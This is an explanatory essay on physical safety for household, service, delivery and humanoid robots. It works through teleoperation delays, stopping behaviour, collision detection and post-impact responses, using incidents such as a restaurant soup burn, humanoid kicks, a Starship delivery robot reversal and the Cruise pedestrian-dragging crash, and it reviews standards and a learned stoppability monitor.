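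A remote operator taking over a household robot, like a driver taking over a car, has to rebuild a picture of the surroundings, and the time this takes varies widely between people. A designer who plans for the average person will leave the slower half without enough time. Drivers' actual times apply less well to remote operators, because a driver sits in the car and knows the rules of the road, whereas an operator may be seeing the kitchen for the first time through a headset. A household robot can also usually stand still and wait, which a car in a motorway lane cannot do.

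That advantage matters more than making operators faster. If an operator needed five seconds to take over and NEO kept walking at its listed speed of 1.4 metres per second, it would cover 7 metres, more than the length of most kitchens. If it stood still during the handover, the only effect on the household would be a five-second delay.

### How far an arm moves before the operator can stop it

Delay causes a separate problem once the operator has control. The picture takes time to reach the operator, who takes time to react, and the command to stop takes time to travel back. Until the command arrives, the robot's hand keeps moving. The distance it covers before it even starts to brake is:

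distance = hand speed × (picture delay + reaction time + command delay)

The table uses an assumed half second for the operator to notice a child's hand at the edge of the headset picture and decide to stop, because this takes longer than a simple reaction. The columns give the sum of the two network delays.

| Speed of the robot's hand | Total delay 0.1 s | Total delay 0.3 s | Total delay 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
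| 0.25 m/s | 15 cm | 20 cm | 38 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 30 cm | 40 cm | 75 cm |
| 1 m/s | 60 cm | 80 cm | 150 cm |

On a good connection, the operator's reaction time accounts for most of the distance, so a faster network helps only a little. Slowing the hand helps much more. To keep the movement within 10 cm at a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the hand could go no faster than 12.5 cm per second.

1X lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second but gives no figure for the remote operator's delay. At that speed, a 70 cm reach takes less than a tenth of a second, too fast for any human to respond. The listed speed is what the hardware can do, and 1X may well set a much lower limit near people. The operator cannot react fast enough to enforce such a limit, so software on the robot has to do it.

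The person in the room may also be moving. At the middle delay, 0.8 seconds pass before braking begins, and someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.28 m in that time. Even if the robot's hand is moving towards them at only 0.25 metres per second, the two close a gap of about 1.5 m. A sensor on the robot that reacted in 0.08 seconds, like the one on the small bench arm described earlier, would cut this to about 15 cm. A remote operator can choose a sensible path through the kitchen, but the robot itself has to protect someone who suddenly steps into that path.

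When the delay is about a second, operators of remote arms tend to make a small movement, wait for the picture to catch up, and then move again. Reaching 60 cm in six such steps adds about six seconds of waiting. This is slow but fairly safe, since the arm is at rest most of the time. A varying delay is harder to adapt to, because the operator cannot tell whether the arm has finished moving or the picture is late. The robot should measure the delay continuously and lower its speed limit as the delay grows.

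### Losing the link or the permission with something in hand

If the connection fails while an operator is using NEO to lift a bowl of hot water, the robot's simplest response is to freeze. Freezing works well when the hand is empty and in the middle of a room, but here it leaves hot water at about the height of a child's face, and the arm may have to hold the bowl there until the battery runs down.

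Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an industrial robot partway through a physical action can create a new risk. Designers therefore need to define a safe way to stop at each stage of a task. A robot carrying the bowl might lower it onto the nearest clear surface, open its hand and step back. If the robot is helping someone out of a chair, it should keep supporting them until they are sitting or standing securely. If it is holding a door, it should let the door go so that nobody is shut in.

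If the connection drops, the operator can no longer help, and the robot has to carry out the exit with its own software. Shapiro reports that most of NEO's features work without a connection, and Segal's account of the onboard control model supports this. But an operator is most likely to be in control when the chore is beyond the robot's own ability, so the connection may fail when the software is least able to cope. One solution is to let the operator start a risky step only if the robot has an exit it can perform alone. If NEO cannot put down a full bowl of water by itself, the operator should empty some of the water before lifting the bowl.

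Gill-Lakhowal also separates withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, and notes that a safe action can still be an unauthorised one. The difference affects what should happen in the kitchen:

- If the link fails, nobody has objected to the chore. The robot can finish its exit and wait for the operator or the resident.
- If the resident ends the session, the operator should lose the video and the controls immediately, even if the bowl is still in the air. The robot then puts the bowl down without anyone watching from outside.
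- If someone shouts "stop" because the bowl is about to hit them, any further movement may be harmful, including the exit.

The robot often cannot tell why a person wants it to stop. A cautious rule would be to halt first, check for people nearby, and then perform the exit slowly while announcing it. A second "stop" would cancel the exit too. Halting leaves the hot water in the air for another second or two, but it protects a person whose arm is already under the bowl.

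Reconnecting is also hazardous because, during a two-second dropout, the operator may have moved their hands half a metre or pressed the same button several times. The robot should discard any commands that arrive late and require a new handover before it follows the operator again.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing this by withdrawing authorisation at random points during a task and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. Engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit. If 300 random withdrawals produced no bad exit, engineers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%, provided that the trials resembled real homes. At a rate of 1%, a robot that loses its connection once a day could still have three or four bad exits a year.

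### The standard for personal care robots

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014, and ISO is revising it. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, told IEEE Spectrum that the new version was moving into final approval in May 2026 (*Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, 2026). The revision covers how to identify hazards, assess risks and describe the situations in which people will use the robot.

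Lee objects that it sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement for the hazards that arise between a person and a robot, where the robot's movement changes what the person does, which changes what the robot senses and does next. Related guidance already recognises unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions as hazards, but manufacturers have no binding criterion to meet.

A factory can simplify the safety problem by restricting the task, the space and the people. Lee argues that a household humanoid cannot be restricted this way, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. Any limit also depends on whose way of walking or reacting counts as normal. Older adults are among the main intended users, but Lee says the groups writing the standard do not systematically represent them.

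IEEE Spectrum's interview includes no reply from the committee. A defender of the revision could answer that homes differ too much for one set of numerical limits, and that a risk assessment lets each manufacturer address the risks of its own robot. Early limits might also fit the first products badly and then be hard to change. Lee worries instead that assumptions will become fixed in products before regulators and users can question them.

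The complaint about enforcement is the weakest part of the criticism, because ISO writes standards and leaves enforcement to governments and courts. The complaint about limits and tests is stronger, at least for command and handover. A standard could set a maximum time between a spoken "stop" and the end of movement, measured with the internet connection off. It could require that a minimum share of visitors, including older ones, correctly identify whether a remote operator is in control. It could also specify how many times a laboratory must cut the link while the robot is holding something. The committee would have to choose the numbers and the test participants, but it could do so without first describing every home.

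## Robots that strike bystanders, and what they do next

Robots already work among the public in restaurants, parks and streets. When one hits somebody, it can add to the injury by continuing to press on the person or by driving into them again.

### Hot soup in a restaurant corridor

On 14 November 2026, a serving robot was carrying galbitang, a hot beef-rib soup, along a corridor in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea. According to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026), security footage shows a young boy walking towards the robot. He looked back for a moment, kept walking and collided with it, and the soup spilled onto his arm. He suffered second-degree burns, and doctors want to monitor the burns for a year.

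김 (2026) reports in *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어…"형사 고소 진행중* that the boy's guardian says he was not running or playing. The guardian blames the lack of a cover and says hot dishes should have been lower on the robot. The guardian is negotiating with the restaurant's insurer and pursuing a criminal complaint, so fault has not been settled.

The load caused the injury. A bump well below the force limits for workbench arms can still tip a bowl. Neither account describes the robot's sensors, mentions staff close enough to stop it, or makes clear whether it braked.

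Braking might not have prevented the burn. When a robot slows down, the liquid it is carrying surges towards whoever is in front. In a bowl 20 cm across, filled to 2 cm below the rim, soup reaches the rim at a steady deceleration of about 2 metres per second squared. If the braking starts suddenly, the soup sloshes and reaches the rim at about half that deceleration. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second would then need half a metre to stop without spilling, and a child can step into that space. The guardian's first suggestion, a lid, is a good one because it would let the robot brake hard. Loading the soup lower down would shorten its fall but might bring it within a toddler's reach.

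### Kicks at robot shows

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. His mother said he was not seriously harmed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes the robot as "likely" a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and lists the cause of the kick as not established.

Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, says without qualification that the robot was a G1, and repeats figures for that model of about 70 pounds (32 kg) and more than 100 newton-metres of torque at its joints. At the end of a 60 cm leg, 100 newton-metres gives a steady push of about 170 N, and a swinging foot also has momentum. The workplace limit for clamping an adult's abdomen is 110 N.

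Prada describes the robot backing away after the kick. The robot may have detected the blow, an operator may have steered it back, or backing away may have been the next move in its routine. According to NDTV, the mother complained that staff reacted slowly.

In an earlier accident, on 12 November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while she was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang with her kindergarten. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, gives both sides' accounts. The kick knocked out two of the girl's milk teeth, and she lost two more during treatment. The museum says the operator misjudged the safe distance during a rehearsal and made an error with the controls.

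The girl's mother, who has watched the security footage, says her daughter stood still while the robot took two steps forward and kicked. She also says there was no barrier and that nobody has given the family the robot's operating log or the operator's training records. The family settled in August 2026, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026). The company that runs the museum's shows confirmed that the robot was a Unitree.

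The operator was holding the controls, but once a kick has begun there is little time to use them. If the foot takes 0.3 seconds to reach a child and the operator needs 0.2 seconds to react, only 0.1 seconds remain for the command to arrive and the leg to stop. Even if the operator cut the power, the leg's momentum would keep it moving.

The audience therefore has to be out of reach before the kick starts. A robot that takes two 40 cm steps and kicks with a 60 cm leg can reach 1.4 m from its starting point, so a rigid barrier must be further away than that. A line on the floor needs to be about 3 m away, because a child could cross it and walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second during a one-second move.

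These distances rely on the robot staying where the organisers expect it to. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid left its planned path during a show and knocked over an elderly spectator, according to the China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊) report *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The magazine also interviewed a manager whose amusement park bans large, fast movements near children and has a safety officer at every show. He said the industry has no common standard, so such precautions are voluntary.

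### A delivery robot that reversed

On 22 September 2023, a Starship delivery robot knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University in Tempe. Two cameras recorded the accident. The police report by Van Buhler (2023), which includes a video analyst's notes, gives this sequence:

1. The robot drove forward about four feet, stopped, and reversed to its starting point as a vehicle tried to enter the garage.
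2. It set off again. When Perez was almost directly behind it, it reversed into her and continued backwards as she fell.
3. It drove forward a few feet, then reversed towards her again as she lay on the ground. According to the analyst, it stopped before hitting her.
4. It waited, then drove away, almost into the path of another vehicle.

The analyst's account supports one strike and one near miss. Van Buhler's mention of the robot changing direction "the second time when it struck Perez" could suggest a second strike, or it could refer to the second of the three reversals, the one that knocked her down.

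Starship told 404 Media that the robot made contact "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle" (*Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, 2024). Van Buhler saw no vehicle trying to enter, or anything else in front of the robot, when it reversed. If he meant the reversal that hit Perez, his account contradicts the company's explanation.

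Van Buhler recorded a cut about four inches long on Perez's arm and pain in her lower back. Perez's lawsuit alleges a spinal fracture (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, July 2026), and her lawyers say she has a lifelong impairment. The robot pushed her over, but hitting the ground may have caused most of her injuries. Low speed therefore offers little protection, because a slow push against the legs can make an older person fall.

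Starship did not explain in its statement what the robot could sense behind it. The robot may have stopped short of Perez the second time because a sensor detected her, a remote operator intervened, or the manoeuvre had ended. Neither Van Buhler nor the analyst mentions a stop button that the passer-by who came to help could have pressed.

An attorney told KYMA that Arizona law requires a person to monitor delivery robots remotely, but it is unclear whether anyone was watching this one. With the delays assumed earlier for a household robot's operator, a delivery robot reversing at 1 metre per second would travel 80 cm before it began to brake, so a remote operator could hardly have prevented the strike. But an operator who saw the strike could have kept the robot still afterwards and prevented the second reversal.

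In September 2025, a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood told reporters that a delivery robot had cut him off and stopped, that his scooter had hit the back of it, and that the robot had then backed into him (KABC, *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter*, 2025).

### Detecting contact without a skin

A robot that has hit someone needs to detect the contact, locate it, classify it and react. A pressure-sensitive skin helps with the first two steps, but many robots have none. They can instead infer contact by comparing the torque their joints should need with the torque the joints actually use.

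The controller has a model of the arm's masses and lengths. For the whole arm, the torque from outside contact is:

τ_ext = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) − τ

Here q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for their speeds and q̈ for their accelerations. M describes the arm's inertia, C how moving joints affect one another, and g the pull of gravity. τ is the motor torque minus friction. If nothing is touching the arm and the model is accurate, τ_ext is zero.

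Acceleration is the difficult part. Most arms measure joint angles, and calculating acceleration from them greatly amplifies small measurement errors. Many controllers therefore compare momentum, p = M(q)q̇, which needs only the speeds. They keep a running estimate r of the outside torque:

r = K [p − p₀ − ∫(τ + Cᵀq̇ − g + r) dt]

The integral sums the momentum changes that the controller already accounts for, and p₀ is the initial momentum. Any other change must come from an outside force, and r follows it with a delay of about 1/K seconds.

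If a motor applies 10 newton-metres of torque to a single joint that swings an arm horizontally, the arm should gain 1.0 unit of angular momentum in a tenth of a second. If it gains only 0.4, the missing 0.6 units mean that an outside torque averaging 6 newton-metres opposed the movement.

The controller needs a threshold because the model is never perfect. Suppose it reports a collision when r reaches 10 newton-metres, and the delay 1/K is 20 milliseconds. With a sudden, steady torque of 30 newton-metres, r reaches the threshold after 8 milliseconds. With 12 newton-metres it takes 36 milliseconds, and with 9 it never gets there.

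The force needed to reach the detection threshold depends on how far the contact is from the joint. At 60 cm, 17 N is enough, but at 10 cm it takes 100 N. An arm can therefore squeeze a hand close to the joint quite hard without detecting it. Lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms. For example, lifting a workpiece 1 kg heavier than expected at 60 cm adds about 6 newton-metres without anyone touching the arm.

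Wheeled robots can make the same comparison using the torque at their wheels. But a three-degree slope pulls on a 35 kg robot with about 18 N of force, which the robot can't tell from a gentle push unless it also measures its tilt.

### Where the contact is, and what kind

A push on a robot arm puts torque only on the joints between the point of contact and the base. If the third joint shows an outside torque and the fourth shows none, the contact is probably on the part between them.

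Comparing the torques at the joints can also show how far along that part the contact is. Suppose an arm with two joints 40 cm apart is stretched out straight, and a sideways push produces a torque of 14 newton-metres at the first joint and 6 at the second. The difference of 8 newton-metres comes from the extra 40 cm of leverage, so the force is 20 newtons and the contact is 30 cm beyond the second joint. If two people push at once, the same readings can fit many combinations of forces and contact points.

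A robot classifies a contact largely by how the torque changes over time. A sharp peak that disappears when the arm stops suggests a bump against someone who could move away. A slow rise may mean a person is guiding the arm on purpose. If the torque remains after the arm stops, something may be trapped, although a person leaning on the arm can produce the same pattern.

This method cannot detect a person who is close to the robot but not pressing on it. After Perez fell, the robot moved away from her, so its motors could not have shown that she was lying behind it. The software could have got that information only from cameras, distance sensors or a stored record of the collision.

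### Freezing, going limp and backing away

Freezing is usually a good response after a brief bump, because the person can step back from a machine that has stopped. It doesn't work if the person is trapped. The standard's contact model gives the hand a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so an arm that freezes while compressing a trapped hand by 3 mm keeps pressing with 225 N, well above the 140 N clamping limit. Cutting the power may not free the hand, because many arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off.

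Going limp is useful when the arm's motors support its own weight and do nothing else, so that a person can push it aside. The motors need power, and the controller needs an accurate figure for the load. If the gripper holds 2 kg that the controller has not allowed for, the arm sinks onto the person with a force of about 20 N. A small child or an unconscious adult may also be unable to push it away.

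A robot that backs away releases a trapped hand without any effort from the person. In the example above, 3 mm of movement removes the force and a few centimetres free the hand. The space behind the arm is probably clear because the arm has just come through it, but somebody may have stepped into it since, and a second injury becomes more likely the further the robot retreats.

| Situation | Freezing | Going limp | Backing away |
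|---|---|---|---|
| An arm bumps someone who can move | Usually enough | Works if the arm's weight is balanced | May hit someone behind it |
| An arm traps a hand against a bench | Keeps pressing | Works if the person can push | Frees the hand if the direction is right |
| A person is lying behind a wheeled robot | Prevents a second strike | May roll on a slope | Drives into the person |
| A person is under a vehicle | Keeps them trapped but does not drag them | May roll on a slope | May drag or crush them |

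A robot has to classify the contact before it responds, because no single response works for every type of contact. An arm should stop first and check whether the force remains. If it does, the arm can move a few centimetres in the direction that reduces the force, then stop again. A wheeled robot or a car should not make this movement, because its wheels or underside may be trapping the person.

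### The Cruise car that pulled over

The best-documented case of a robot responding wrongly after hitting someone involves a driverless car in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, another car struck a woman and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped after detecting a person, according to Fortune (2024). Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m) and severely injured her.

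Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent identified three errors. The car failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. As a result, it kept moving instead of making an emergency stop.

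Pulling over is normally a way to reach a minimum risk condition, the place or posture a machine should reach when it cannot continue safely. It makes sense after a scrape along the side, because other traffic may hit a car standing in the road, but it was disastrous with a person underneath. The car had detected a collision but mislocated and misclassified it, so it responded in a way meant for a different kind of accident.

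Comparing expected and measured force might have given a warning, but only once the car was already dragging her, and the signal would have been hard to interpret. Dragging a 60 kg person over asphalt takes roughly 350 N, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.6. A one-degree slope has almost the same effect on a two-tonne car, so the car would have needed an accurate measurement of the slope to tell the difference.

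Cruise paid for both investigations, and the legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, which is a good reason for caution about the firm's account of the companies' conduct. The technical findings are easier to trust because they are unfavorable to Cruise's software.

Fortune reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had failed to disclose that the car then dragged her. An accident report that ends at the first stop can leave out later movement that caused much of the harm.

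### What the machine must know before it moves

Before any movement beyond a short release, the control system needs the answers to four questions:

- **Where is the person?** If the sensors detected someone before the collision and have not detected them leaving, the software should assume they are still there. Losing track of a person does not mean that the space is empty.
- **Is the machine holding, pinning or touching anyone?** Sensors on top of a vehicle may not see underneath it, and a gripper can catch a sleeve without producing much torque.
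- **Is the whole path clear?** The check has to cover everything that will move, including the robot's rear end, its elbow and its load.
- **Where is the machine, and what is it carrying?** An error about its position can make a dangerous manoeuvre look sensible, and a sudden start can spill hot soup.

If any answer is missing, the machine should stay where it is and call for help. The main objection is that false alarms would leave robots blocking pavements and cars blocking traffic. For small robots, the burden seems modest. A Starship employee told Van Buhler that 19 robots were out in Tempe that day. If each had one false alarm a day and clearing it took three minutes, someone would spend about an hour a day clearing alarms for the whole fleet.

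A stationary car is more of a problem because another vehicle may hit it or it may delay an ambulance. Hazard lights can reduce the risk of another collision, and a person can still decide to move the car after checking underneath. After a suspected collision with a pedestrian, the car should wait by default, because moving without this check can turn a survivable injury into a fatal one.

The machine should also save its sensor data before it moves. After a city bus hit a Starship delivery robot in Tallinn on 26 October 2026, the transport company alleged that the robot had left the scene before police arrived. Starship replied that its data showed someone had moved the robot to a safe spot beside the road, where it stayed for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Investigators can settle such a dispute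 only if the record covers the robot's movements both before and after the collision.

### Who should authorise the next movement

If a robot arm is squeezing someone's hand, its controller should be able to release the hand without waiting for permission, provided that the movement is slow, covers only a few centimetres and stops if the force rises.

After that, a person who can see all around the machine should decide whether it moves again. In a restaurant this could be a waiter, and at a robot show the safety officer. If someone is under a car, the rescue crew should decide, as they can lift the car instead of driving it. Whoever decides should follow the same restart rules as in a factory cell.

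A remote operator should let the machine move only if the cameras show the whole area, including the ground close to the wheels, or if someone at the scene confirms that it is clear. If a robot kicks someone at a show because its operator misjudged the situation, that operator should not be the only person who decides that it is safe to continue.

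## Stopping a walking humanoid that falls when its power is cut

Freezing or going limp after a collision can work for a machine that stays upright by itself, but a walking humanoid needs its motors to correct its balance continually. If they lose power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a test cell around a small humanoid to find out how much of the usual machine protection still works.

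### Falls as a hazard

A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually lock its joints and lose power safely. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) explain that locking a humanoid's joints does not make it safe, because designers have to assume that the locked pose is unstable. They give the average humanoid's size as 163 cm and 66 kg, and warn that one could trap a pet, a toddler or an older person underneath it.

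The robot in the Siemens cell is a smaller Unitree G1, about 1.3 m tall and 35 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 60 cm in a fall, it releases about 200 joules. In the contact model for robot arms, a person's chest absorbs only about 1.6 joules in a hit at the 280 N impact limit. Most of the energy of a fall would go into the floor and the robot itself, but if just 1% went into a person's chest, the force would exceed that limit.

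Cutting the power also makes the robot fall harder. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compares four ways for a G1 to fall and reports the highest accelerations and joint forces when the motors stop pushing.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. The largest type, with 18 events, is a humanoid falling onto a person. Another six events are mishaps during a stop or restart. These counts depend on which events the researchers collected, so they do not show how often humanoids fall on people.

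### One foot or two

A humanoid cannot always stop on the spot even with its motors running. To come to rest, it needs a foot far enough ahead to push back against its forward motion. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height h above the ground, that distance is:

distance ahead of the centre of mass = speed × √(h / g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers call this spot the capture point. If a foot already covers it, the robot can stop without another step. Otherwise it has to step there to avoid falling.

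Suppose the robot's centre of mass is 70 cm high and it is standing on one foot, with its toes 12 cm ahead of the centre of mass. It can stop without another step only if it is moving forward at less than about 0.45 metres per second. If the other foot is already on the ground, with its toes 30 cm ahead, the limit rises to about 1.1 metres per second. A robot that freezes on one foot may also fall sideways, whatever its forward speed, because a walking robot on one foot is normally tipping towards the side where the other foot will land.

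Ding and colleagues say that a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish its step before it can stand still. The time this takes depends on when the stop signal arrives, so designers have to plan for the longest case. Braking harder does not always help, because a sudden halt can make the robot fall. The robot therefore has a minimum safe stopping time, which conventional machines do not have.

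### From the light curtain to a standstill

In the Siemens cell, the G1 walks between two stations along a conveyor, picking up a one-inch cube at one and putting it down at the other. Its workspace is about 3 m by 1.5 m. The conveyor closes off most of the edge, and a light curtain covers the side where people can enter.

Suppose someone walks through the curtain while the robot is carrying the cube. The curtain signals an input module, which filters out brief electrical disturbances. A safety-rated controller then sends a stop message by radio. A computer on the robot receives it and tells the walking policy to stand still. Ding and colleagues give these times for each step:

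| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain reacts | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured setting |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a timeout of 192 ms | Measured delay, configured timeout |
| Robot's computer receives the message | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measured from video |

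With the usual radio delays, the total is between 0.37 and 1.12 seconds. In the slowest case, the steps before the message reaches the robot take only 100 ms and the robot takes the rest, so a faster light curtain would make almost no difference.

After the stop, the robot stays on its feet until someone clears the entrance and confirms the reset at a control panel. This halt does not fit the stop categories well. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but it looks more like category 2 as long as the robot needs its motors to stand. IFA does not list category 2 for emergency stops.

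The robot also has its own laser scanner, which makes it stop for nearby obstacles. Ding and colleagues leave the scanner out of their safety argument because they have not established how reliable it is.

### How far away the curtain has to be

The formula for fixed arms, S = K × T + C, also applies here, with the robot's long stopping time as T. Ding and colleagues use a worst-case T of about 1.1 seconds, which includes the longest usual radio delay of 39 ms, but they don't publish a value for S. Because the system accepts late messages until the timeout expires at 192 ms, a cautious calculation should use 192 ms instead of 39 ms, which raises T to 1.27 seconds.

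The table assumes a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick, which makes C 0.128 m. The last row adds the distance the robot could cover if it walked towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second and did not slow down until the very end.

| Assumption | Stopping time T | Required distance S |
|---|---|---|
| Longest usual radio delay | 1.1 s | 1.89 m |
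| Radio timeout | 1.27 s | 2.16 m |
| Radio timeout, robot approaching the curtain | 1.27 s | 2.80 m |

All three distances are greater than the cell's 1.5 m width, so if the curtain ran along a 3 m side, no point in the cell would be far enough from it. If it ran along a 1.5 m side, the robot would have to keep its whole body, including its arms, within the 84 cm of the cell farthest from the curtain in the second case, and within the farthest 20 cm in the third.

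The alternative is to put the curtain further out. A strip 2.16 m deep along the 3 m side would take up 6.5 square metres of floor, compared with 4.5 for the cell itself, which is a lot for one small robot moving one-inch cubes. The strip also does not allow for a fall towards the curtain, in which a G1 could cover about 1.3 m of floor in front of its feet.

Ding and colleagues propose restricting where the robot walks and how fast it approaches the open side, both of which would reduce the distance. Shortening the stopping time would help most. If the robot could always come to a standstill within 0.3 seconds, the second distance would fall from 2.16 m to about 1.04 m.

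### Why the humanoid has no failure rate

The conventional Siemens emergency stop described earlier cuts the power with two switches called contactors. Their dangerous failure rate is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 79,000 years. Engineers can calculate this rate because they know how many switching operations a contactor lasts and what share of its failures are dangerous. If the first contactor sticks, the second can still cut the power, and the controller checks both.

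In the humanoid cell, the radio link, the robot's computer and the balancing policy take the place of contactors. The computer is an ordinary commercial model with no safety rating, and the policy is the manufacturer's own software. Nobody has established how often this part of the chain fails dangerously, or how the policy behaves when a sensor or motor fails. Without a failure rate for this part, nobody can assign a performance level to the whole chain, even with good figures for the light curtain and the controller.

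Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". A conventional machine stays in its safe state without energy or working software. The G1 needs both to stay standing, so a flat battery or a software crash can make it fall even after a successful stop.

It would take about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that the robot has fewer than one such failure per million hours, the upper limit for PL d and SIL 2. About 340 robots would have to run continuously for a year to reach that total, and a new version of the balancing policy could invalidate the result.

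Prather and Keller object, more fundamentally, that failures per hour are a poor measure of instability. Whether a humanoid stays up depends on what it is doing and on the floor, and it can fall over even when every part works as designed. They prefer a success rate for the behaviour under stated conditions, plus the kind of analysis carmakers use to find situations their automated systems cannot handle. This seems right for stopping, but the computer and motors can still break at random, so a certifier would also need their hourly failure rates.

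### Twelve lost connections

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the network cable and stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall.

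This shows that the robot can treat loss of signal as a command to stop, which is essential for a radio link. But 12 successes are compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. The slowest trial also took slightly longer than the sum of the timeout, the robot's reception time and its longest stop, which is about 1.2 seconds, so the "worst case" in the table may not be the worst that can happen.

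The trials interrupted only communication. A fault in the balancing policy, which Ding and colleagues treat as a separate hazard, could leave the robot unable to act on a stop message that arrives on time. Until someone can quantify that risk, they suggest limiting the robot's walking speed and how often it has to make such stops, and providing physical protection against falls. They left stopping distances at different speeds and the rate of unnecessary stops for a later study.

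### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate, while a humanoid works, which positions and movements it can stop safely from. Their robot is also a G1 that moves objects to and from a conveyor.

When someone triggers a stop, a fallback controller takes over from the working policy and tries to bring the robot to its minimum risk condition, which here means standing upright with both feet on the ground and its arms beside its body. For a robot in state x, meaning its current posture and motion, the researchers define safe-stoppability as a probability:

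V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the stance within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way, if the stop begins in state x)

The state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold α. This definition is specific to one fallback controller, so a better controller could make more states stoppable without any change to the robot.

The network learns V from examples of successful and failed stops. Collecting these on a real robot would mean letting it fall or hit things repeatedly, so the researchers copy each recorded state into a simulator, start the fallback controller there and label the state "safe" or "unsafe" according to the result. Although each label has only two possible values, the network can still learn a probability. If 90 of 100 similar states end in a good stop, training moves its estimate toward 0.9.

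Most moments in a task are easy to judge, so labelling them all equally often wastes simulation time. The researchers' method, PRISM, concentrates on the difficult ones:

1. It trains a first network on states taken at regular intervals from three runs of the task.
2. It checks the network against a separate set of labelled states and uses the largest errors to mark out the regions where the network is unreliable.
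3. It adds three new runs, taking many closely spaced states from the unreliable regions and few from the rest.
4. It labels the new states in the simulator, retrains the network and repeats the process.

The unreliable regions tend to lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where a small change in posture determines whether the stop succeeds.

### Results in simulation and on the robot

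The table compares PRISM with sampling at regular intervals, once with about the same number of labelled states and once with the same number of runs.

| Test | Sampling | Runs | Labelled states | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation | Regular | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation | Regular | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
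| Robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Robot | Regular | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Robot | Regular | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

In simulation, PRISM performs almost as well as regular sampling from the same 54 runs, with about 40% fewer labels. On the robot, it recognises slightly more unsafe states than regular sampling from 33 runs but raises more false alarms. Sun and colleagues consider this caution desirable. Changing the threshold could probably have produced a similar trade-off, so these figures don't show that PRISM is more accurate on a real robot.

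The robot results come from five runs that the network had not seen before. Each run contains thousands of consecutive states that closely resemble one another, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated states would. The researchers recorded the real robot's movements, with an augmented-reality headset showing a virtual workspace around it, but they simulated the stops used to label the states. The 94.1% therefore measures agreement with the simulator, and the monitor would learn any error in how the simulator models a G1 braking on a real floor.

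If 35% of the states in the test were unsafe, as in the training data, then out of 1,000 states the monitor would flag about 329 of the 350 unsafe ones and miss about 21. It would also raise about 195 false alarms among the 650 safe ones, so more than a third of its alarms would be false.

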